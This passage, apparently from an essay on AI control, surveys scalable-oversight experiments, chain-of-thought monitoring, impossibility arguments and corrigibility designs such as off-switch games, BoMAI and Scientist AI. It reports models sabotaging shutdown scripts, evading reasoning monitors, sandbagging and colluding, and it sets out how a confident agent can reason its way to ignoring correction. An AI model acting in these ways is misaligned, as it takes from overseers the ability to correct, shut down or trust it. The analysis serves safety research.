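The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic. They expect each generation of controllable AI systems to help people control the next one. On this view, people would oversee even a system far beyond them with help from systems they already trust, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how often such a chain would hold. They used four games in which one player tries to defeat oversight and the other, the guard, tries to prevent this:

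- In Mafia, five villagers have to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side after two models have argued.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program, and the guard has to notice it. The program must still pass its ordinary tests.
- In Wargames, an AI at an invented company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model decides what happens.

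They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the guard has a rating of $E_G$ in a particular game and its opponent has a rating of $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the guard wins one time in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

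Adding a model between the guard and its opponent can help. If a game gives guards a 400-point advantage over opponents with the same general rating, a guard wins half the time against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher. The guard could instead oversee a model rated 200 points above it, which would then guard against the final opponent. Each guard would have a 200-point advantage and win 76% of the time, so the whole chain would succeed 58% of the time. With two models in the middle, this would fall to 56%, because one more step can go wrong.

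Engels and colleagues estimated how likely the best possible chain was to succeed when the final opponent's general rating was 400 points above the first guard's. The chance was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. It was 51.7% in Debate, where a judge tossing a coin would score 50%. The chances generally fell as the gap grew.

These estimates come from trends fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, which the researchers had told to deceive the guard. They are not forecasts of what a real superintelligence would do. Some of the detailed results are also less discouraging than the overall estimates. In Debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often mainly because their hidden flaws were more likely to work, and they were no better at hiding the flaws that did.

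Belrose and Pope are right that machines can help with oversight, but help at each step is not enough when there are many steps. If each generation has a 95% chance of successfully overseeing the next, ten generations will all succeed only about 60% of the time. That figure assumes the steps are independent, and they may not be. A teacher who misspells a word may have pupils who go on to teach the wrong spelling and mark it as correct. A flaw that the first overseer misses could be passed on in the same way, and no later overseer might notice it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

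They also point out that people may have to succeed repeatedly. If there is a 10% risk each year of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to one half in about six and a half years. The optimistic view is more plausible if the gaps between generations of AI stay small and people can check some of the work independently at every step.

### Reading a model's reasoning

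Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Overseers can read this reasoning as well as check the model's actions. Another model can read it much faster than people could and alert them when something looks wrong. OpenAI monitors chains of thought this way both for its own work with its most capable models and for outside users who let the models use tools.

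OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra is harder to monitor by reading its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text, which it takes as a sign that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

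OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. It also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If one model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80% of cases, it raises 80 flags. If the model's successor misbehaves 80 times and the monitor catches half of cases, it raises 40. Flags have halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth. Lower monitorability therefore makes good monitoring results harder to interpret.

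Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, is "deeply worried" by the trend, according to the technology news site The Stack. He describes this kind of monitoring as a core part of OpenAI's strategy, with "no good substitute now". OpenAI concludes that developers need other ways to check whether a model is aligned.

Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would help only if the model did its important reasoning in words. A controller like the one at TCV produces no written reasoning, and a model working in an unfamiliar environment might use ideas that people have no words for.

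### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers argue that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its version of the argument on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that does the opposite of whatever the first predicts it will do.

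Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that there is a checker that can tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Running $T$ harms nobody, because it has no connection to the outside world.
3. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ ever stops, does something harmful.
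4. The new program harms people if $T$ stops, and otherwise it does not.
5. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether $T$ stops, for any $T$ and $I$.
6. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody could compute whether it will do harm, so nobody could reliably contain it. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends this difficulty to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

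The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program, which people don't need. Engineers have no test that works for every possible structure, but they can design a bridge simple enough to calculate. Similarly, a program that counts to 1,000 and stops obviously halts, despite Turing's theorem. A checker could also be allowed to answer "don't know", and people could refuse to run anything it cannot prove safe. This would reject many harmless programs, but that may be acceptable.

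Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of programs, and already do so for tasks such as train scheduling. But they think a superintelligence restricted in this way would be useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change, because it would need to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world.

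People can restrict what a system does without restricting what it computes. Suppose a simple program stands between a plasma controller and the magnetic coils, and blocks any voltage above a certain limit. Engineers could prove that the coils never receive more than the limit, even if the controller runs a program that nobody can predict, because they need only examine the simple program. The proof assumes that the controller has no other route to the coils, which the engineers would have to ensure separately.

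It is much harder to say what should be proved. A voltage limit fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" precisely enough for a proof, for the same reasons that nobody knows how to write a complete objective. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that an operation that harms humans exists. Another difficulty is that nobody designed today's large neural networks to be easy to check. Aguirre thinks that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, might in theory lead to a superintelligence that people can control, but he says this would require almost completely reversing current priorities.

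People can settle some cases of a problem that no program can solve in general, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples shows. A *busy beaver* is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no program can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best known five-state machine, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver, because about 40 others might run for longer and then stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that none of them does, and the proof assistant Coq checked the proof. But a slightly larger case can be far harder. The six-state case is still open, and one six-state machine is known to run for more than $10^{36534}$ steps before it stops.

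Other impossibility arguments can be tested in the same way, by asking whether they rule out every system people might build or only a perfect guarantee for all of them. In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy collects limits from fields including control theory, economics and cybersecurity, and adds examples of past AI failures. He considers this a strong case that "complete control" is impossible. It may well be, but people do not have complete control of aeroplanes or power stations either, and these limits do not show that AI cannot be controlled well enough.

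Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments are about advanced AI in particular. He says that a superintelligent adviser must by definition have different values from ours, since it would not be very useful otherwise. But an accountant can be useful because she knows more than her client, even if they want the same thing. He also argues that if malicious people can't control an AI, the rest of us can't either. But a bank vault that opens only when two officers turn their keys together keeps out a thief acting alone, and the bank can still open it. His broader point, that systems become harder to control as they become more capable and autonomous, is more convincing, but it describes a tendency and doesn't show that control is impossible.

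Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry make a different kind of argument, about machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. Over time, whatever parts or programs survive and spread better will become more common, even if no one intends it. Ellen and Landry argue that these machines need different conditions than people do, and that no control system could detect and correct all their effects on the world. Their argument would apply even to machines that started out aligned, because it does not depend on a bad objective or a deceptive system.

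The argument is worth taking seriously for machines that people have left to run unattended indefinitely. But it rests on an unproven claim that evolution would outpace correction, and people correct for some kinds of evolution quite well, for example by updating the flu vaccine every year. It also doesn't cover systems that can't reproduce and that people regularly inspect and replace.

So the fifth premise has no general proof, and it is false in some machine-only environments. People can oversee a system there if they can check its results promptly and undo its mistakes, as they could with the plasma. The premise is most likely to be true where harm appears late or cannot be undone, and where people's only evidence that the system is safe is another machine's report.

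## Alternatives to a fixed objective

Stuart Russell proposes to address wrong objectives by building machines that don't assume they know the right one. Other researchers propose confining the system to a small part of the world, making it avoid anything unfamiliar, or building a system that only makes predictions. Each proposal is meant to make at least one of the five premises false, and each reduces what the system can do. All are hardest to apply where people cannot assess what happens.

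### Machines that are unsure what people want

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues described what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person says and does. For example, if the person walks past the lift and takes the stairs, she probably prefers stairs, unless the lift is broken. A machine that expects to learn more from her has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

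The instruction to serve this person's preferences is fixed, but it refers to her preferences without listing them, so whoever writes it doesn't have to foresee every situation. The proposal therefore contradicts the fourth premise, that a fixed objective does not determine what good behaviour is. It also weakens the fifth by giving the machine a reason to let people correct it.

*The Off-Switch Game*, which the same four researchers published in 2017, examines that reason. A machine can act, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting a person either allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it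 is bad, so deferring is worth 8. If she judges wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.2e\times 20 \;=\; 8-12e$$

Deferring is therefore better than acting only when $e$ is below 1/3. The general theorem is that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action.

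Someone who cannot tell good actions from bad ones may judge no better than chance. Then $e$ is 1/2, deferring is worth 2, and the machine does better by acting without asking. If she refuses whenever she is unsure, deferring is worth nothing. The machine therefore has the least reason to defer where human judgement is poorest, as it would be in many machine-only environments.

### Whether the machine keeps listening

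The machine's reason to defer to people also weakens as it learns what they want. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it gains nothing more by consulting them, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky calls *fully updated deference*.

Suppose the machine in the example becomes 99% sure that the action is good. It then prefers to defer to the person only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If she is wrong 10% of the time and tells it to stop, it lowers the probability that the action is good only to about 92%, and expects to gain 7.5 by ignoring her. Had it been only 80% sure, as it was originally, the same order would have lowered the probability to 31%, and the machine would have had good reason to obey.

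One reply is that this does no harm, because if the machine really knows what she wants, she would want it to override her mistake. A second reply is that a machine which starts with a broad enough range of possibilities will not become confident of something false. Both replies assume that the truth is among the possibilities the machine considers. Suppose the agent in charge of the school timetable is unsure how much reading matters but never considers that music might matter. When the head teacher objects to losing music lessons, the agent can explain her objection only as a mistake. It then raises its estimate of $e$ and has even less reason to listen to her. Ryan Carey made a similar point in 2018 with examples in which a programming error in the machine's model of human preferences leads it to ignore an order to shut down.

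The objection seems logically right to me, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether people can discover the machine's error in some other way. In the school example they could, because they would notice unhappy pupils. In an environment they can't assess, they and the machine might never find out.

### Accepting correction regardless

A *corrigible* system accepts correction, including being switched off, even when the correction conflicts with its current goals. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, examines a simple approach in which designers compensate the system for whatever it would lose by shutting down. If finishing its work is worth 10 to the system and shutting down is worth 0, they add 10 to the value of shutting down. The system then has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button, but it also has no reason to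 keep the button working, so it might let the wiring fail.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, presented in 2025, Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person and the machine see the same things. They proved that the machine may then do best by avoiding the off switch, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. If the machine has evidence that an action is safe but cannot share it, the person may needlessly refuse when asked. Letting the two exchange a few messages can even make the machine defer less.

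Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also from 2025, makes deference the agent's first goal instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing its task. No success at the task can make up for a failure to defer, so becoming certain gives the agent no reason to stop deferring. In the example with a person who judges no better than a coin toss, it would defer and get 2 instead of 4. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in his model of the game. He also proves that if someone can tamper with the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever resist correction.

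The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would try to use its time well whether it had an hour or a year, but it would not give up anything to extend the hour to a year.

Tests of whether language models accept being shut down have produced mixed results. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research found that several models working on simple maths problems sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, despite instructions to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested complied once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task, so unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to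 undermine legitimate human oversight even when their own ethical judgement disagrees, though they may object openly or refuse to take part. The constitution describes the behaviour Anthropic wants, which training may or may not produce.

Corrigibility keeps the off switch working, but people also have to know when to use it. If they can't tell good actions from bad ones, they can only choose a rule in advance. In the example, always allowing the action is worth 4, the same as having no switch, and always refusing it is worth 0.

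### Shrinking the world the system cares about

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that maximises reward but is limited in where and when it can earn any. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns no reward.

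BoMAI maximizes only its reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then that reward is settled, so gaining power outside the room would not increase it. The third premise does not hold for this design, because BoMAI acts only in a room with a person in it.

The first main result is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. BoMAI is more likely to hand over when it expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability of a handover falls to zero as it runs out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues expect its performance to go far beyond the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those BoMAI considers. To satisfy this assumption, BoMAI has to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody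 can build it.

The other main result concerns a danger that the sealed room does not remove. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator gives. As with the box and the camera, its observations may fit both theories. If BoMAI believed the memory theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the memory.

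To prevent this, the designers penalise theories for the memory they need during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a theory's initial weight by a number $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is one half, needing 20 extra cells reduces a theory's initial weight to less than a millionth of what it would otherwise be. A theory in which BoMAI's current reward depends on its effects outside the room must track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking the room alone. If it always takes more, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless theories approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe.

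The only evidence for that assumption is a comparison of game-playing programs, in which programs for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also covers only what happens eventually. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it had learned enough about the world to make elaborate plans.

Even a harmless BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can learn from a bad answer and try again. They suggest asking BoMAI for the best argument against its own next proposal, much as in debate. But people can try again only if the bad answer does no permanent damage. If the operator asks for a pipe coating and leaves with one that releases poison after 12 years, the poison doesn't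 reduce BoMAI's reward, because the episode ended long before. The sealed room works best for questions whose answers people can check, such as mathematical proofs.

### Dividing the work among services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes limiting each AI system's task instead of confining the system. Many AI services would each do one bounded job with a fixed budget of time and computing power. One might design a circuit, another test the design and a third look for cheaper materials. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including developing new services, without any single system having both broad goals and wide access.

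According to this proposal, a system that learns well everywhere doesn't have to be a single agent that acts wherever it can. No theorem supports the proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that narrow agents might be safe enough if their knowledge and possible actions stay within one field, such as driving a car. But it warns that narrow systems could collude. The agents in OpenAI's July test were also meant to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages.

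Services can also do harm without colluding, as the narrow trading programs may have done in the sudden market crashes. The controller at TCV is a better example for Drexler because it has a single job and a result that can be checked. Task-limited services can therefore work in a machine-only environment if people can check what each service does and what the services do together.

### Avoiding what has never happened before

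An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, however dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a more cautious agent. It collects theories about its environment, starting with the most probable, until the total probability it assigns them exceeds $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to BoMAI's memory penalty.) It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of these theories predicts.

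Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.6 under every theory. An unfamiliar action gives 0.9 under a theory the agent considers 90% likely, and 0 under a theory it considers 10% likely. The unfamiliar action has the higher average reward, 0.81. But if $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent has to consider both theories, so it values the unfamiliar action at 0 and chooses the familiar one. If $\beta$ is 0.85, it considers only the first theory and chooses the unfamiliar action.

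An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so a mentor sometimes chooses its actions. The agent asks for help when it estimates that the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that the event is simple enough for the agent's theories to include it. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own initiative is at least

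$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the weight the agent initially gives to the true environment $\mu$. The number $c_E$ is the weight, relative to $\mu$, of a theory that matches $\mu$ exactly except that all reward stops forever if $E$ happens. For example, if $E$ is the bursting of a dam, then until the dam bursts, any observation that counts against this theory counts equally against the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the theory seriously and leaves the dam alone.

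Nobody has to tell the agent about dams, or even know that a burst dam would be bad. The result therefore reduces the damage a badly written objective can do, which weakens the fourth premise. But the agent must be extremely cautious. If $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first would help, because the agent would then give the true environment more weight.

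The agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But with enough pessimism, it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take.

### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores an agent by its chance of getting through all its decisions without a catastrophe, calculated by multiplying its chances of avoiding one at each decision. The paper's approach does not require weighing theories about the whole world.

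The agent learns only by asking a mentor what to do. To apply the answers elsewhere, it relies on the assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

In this formula, $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ by taking action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do there. The distance $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ measures how much two situations differ, and $L$ limits how quickly the danger can grow with that difference.

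This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Situations may fall into so many unrelated groups that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess, and the small risks from each guess add up.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. It can then follow its best guess of that policy, and ask the mentor whenever the current situation is too unlike those in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. With enough time, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of decisions it asks about approaches zero.

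That share may approach zero slowly. If a single number describes each situation, the theorem's upper limit on questions grows roughly as $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ steps, leaving out constants and slower-growing factors. That is about 100,000 questions in a million steps, or about 720,000 if ten numbers describe each situation. A system that acts every millisecond takes a million steps in under 17 minutes, so even the smaller figure would mean 100 questions a second. The system might need to ask far fewer questions than the limit, but no person could answer at anything close to that rate.

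As a cheaper substitute for a mentor, developers already train one model to imitate people, then penalise a second model for actions to which the imitator assigns low probability. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Russell argue that this fails for a sufficiently advanced agent. A good imitator's predictions are uncertain in situations it has never seen, so they cannot rule out simple but strange behaviour there.

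For example, an imitator might give a probability of one in a thousand to a person repeating the same message. An agent that starts repeating it then incurs a penalty of about 10 bits. Once the pattern is clear, the imitator gives a high probability to more of the same, so each further repetition adds almost no penalty. An agent that benefits from the repetition can therefore seek out an unfamiliar situation and do something there that no person would do. The four researchers suggest replacing the rule in their title with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". An imitator that followed this rule would give an action a low probability whenever it was unsure that a person would take it, and would ask for help if it was too unsure.

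All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues write that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. In a machine-only environment, no human mentor can show the system what to do, so a cautious system would stay out. This makes the third premise false, but it also makes the system useless there. If a person tells it to go in anyway, its caution does not protect anyone if that decision is a mistake.

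A machine could sometimes be the mentor, since Cohen and Hutter allow any policy that people know to be safe. At TCV, for example, the conventional controller could have been the mentor while a new one learned. But people could trust the conventional controller only because they had checked its results.

### Systems that only predict

Bengio and his colleagues propose a *Scientist AI*, designed to understand the world without trying to change it. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and the means to act. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits its actions to answering questions with probabilities.

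The Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An *inference machine* then uses all these theories to estimate the probability of an answer. If the data include the sentence "this coating is safe", a language model that imitates text may learn to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI is meant to treat the sentence as a fact about what someone wrote, and to consider whether the claim was true, mistaken or a lie.

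One use would be to check the actions that other systems propose. Suppose three theories with weights of 70%, 25% and 5% fit what people know about a coating. The first two predict no harm, and the third predicts a 40% chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is 2%, so a check that blocks anything above 1% would reject the coating. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would approve it.

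Bengio and colleagues expect the predictions to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because each consistent question has only one correct probability under the training objective. This guarantee holds in the limit, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the methods working at the scale of today's largest models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, argues formally that the conditions that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception.

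A prediction can still affect the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by prompting customers to withdraw their money. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a predictor could in effect choose which one does. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. They would also start it afresh for each question, so that it carries no plans over, and would never reward it for what happens after it answers.

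It is harder to prevent people from turning predictions into actions. Someone could ask the predictor which of 1,000 voltages is most likely to keep a plasma in place, apply that voltage, report what happened and ask again. If a program does this 10,000 times a second, the program and the predictor together are a plasma controller. If the question is broader, such as which action is most likely to increase a company's profits, they are an agent pursuing a fixed objective, and the first four premises can apply again.

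Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could make the Scientist AI part of an agent, deliberately or not. They propose that another copy of it check each question and answer for danger, and they also call for laws and treaties. The 2026 paper likewise concedes that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from making the predictor part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component, alongside independent verification and controls on what the system can do.

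A Scientist AI that only predicts does not act in machine-only environments, so the third premise does not hold for it. Using it to check other systems also gives a reason to doubt the fifth premise, because people who cannot follow a system's actions may still understand a forecast that their water will contain poison in 12 years. This is an advantage over an off switch or a mentor, because the forecast could give people information to base their decision on.

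People would still need grounds to trust the predictor's forecasts. If it gives each of 1,000 actions a 1% chance of failure, they can check whether about ten fail. This test does not work for forecasts of rare disasters or of harm that takes decades to appear, and accuracy on short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones. The predictor must also be at least as capable as the system it checks and fast enough to keep up with it.

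### What each proposal gives up

Suppose the water company could consult any of these systems about its pipes. An assistance-game machine would lose the least capability, because it can do anything a fixed-objective system can but stops to ask when it expects the answer to be useful. If it is confident about a new coating and knows that the engineers can't judge long-term effects, it has little reason to ask. Making it corrigible would give the engineers a dependable veto, but they would wrongly reject some good coatings.

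BoMAI cannot act directly on the world, and its reward does not depend on what happens after the episode. It could give the company brilliant advice, but its reward would not favour a coating that is still safe in 12 years over one that merely looks safe today. Drexler's services lack the efficiency of a single system that handles the whole problem. A service that tests coatings for poison might catch the fault, but only if someone thought to commission one.

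The pessimistic agent avoids novel actions, so it would probably recommend a coating that engineers already use. That would protect the company from an unprecedented disaster, but the company would miss most of the savings it wanted. The Scientist AI does not act, so the company has to choose a coating from a list of probabilities. This is a minor drawback when the decision takes a month, but it rules out work that needs much faster decisions, such as controlling a plasma.

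Companies under commercial pressure can most easily adopt the proposals for slow, high-stakes decisions, where a mistake does much more harm than a delay. Adoption is hardest in fast environments such as trading, where a system that waits for a person can't compete.
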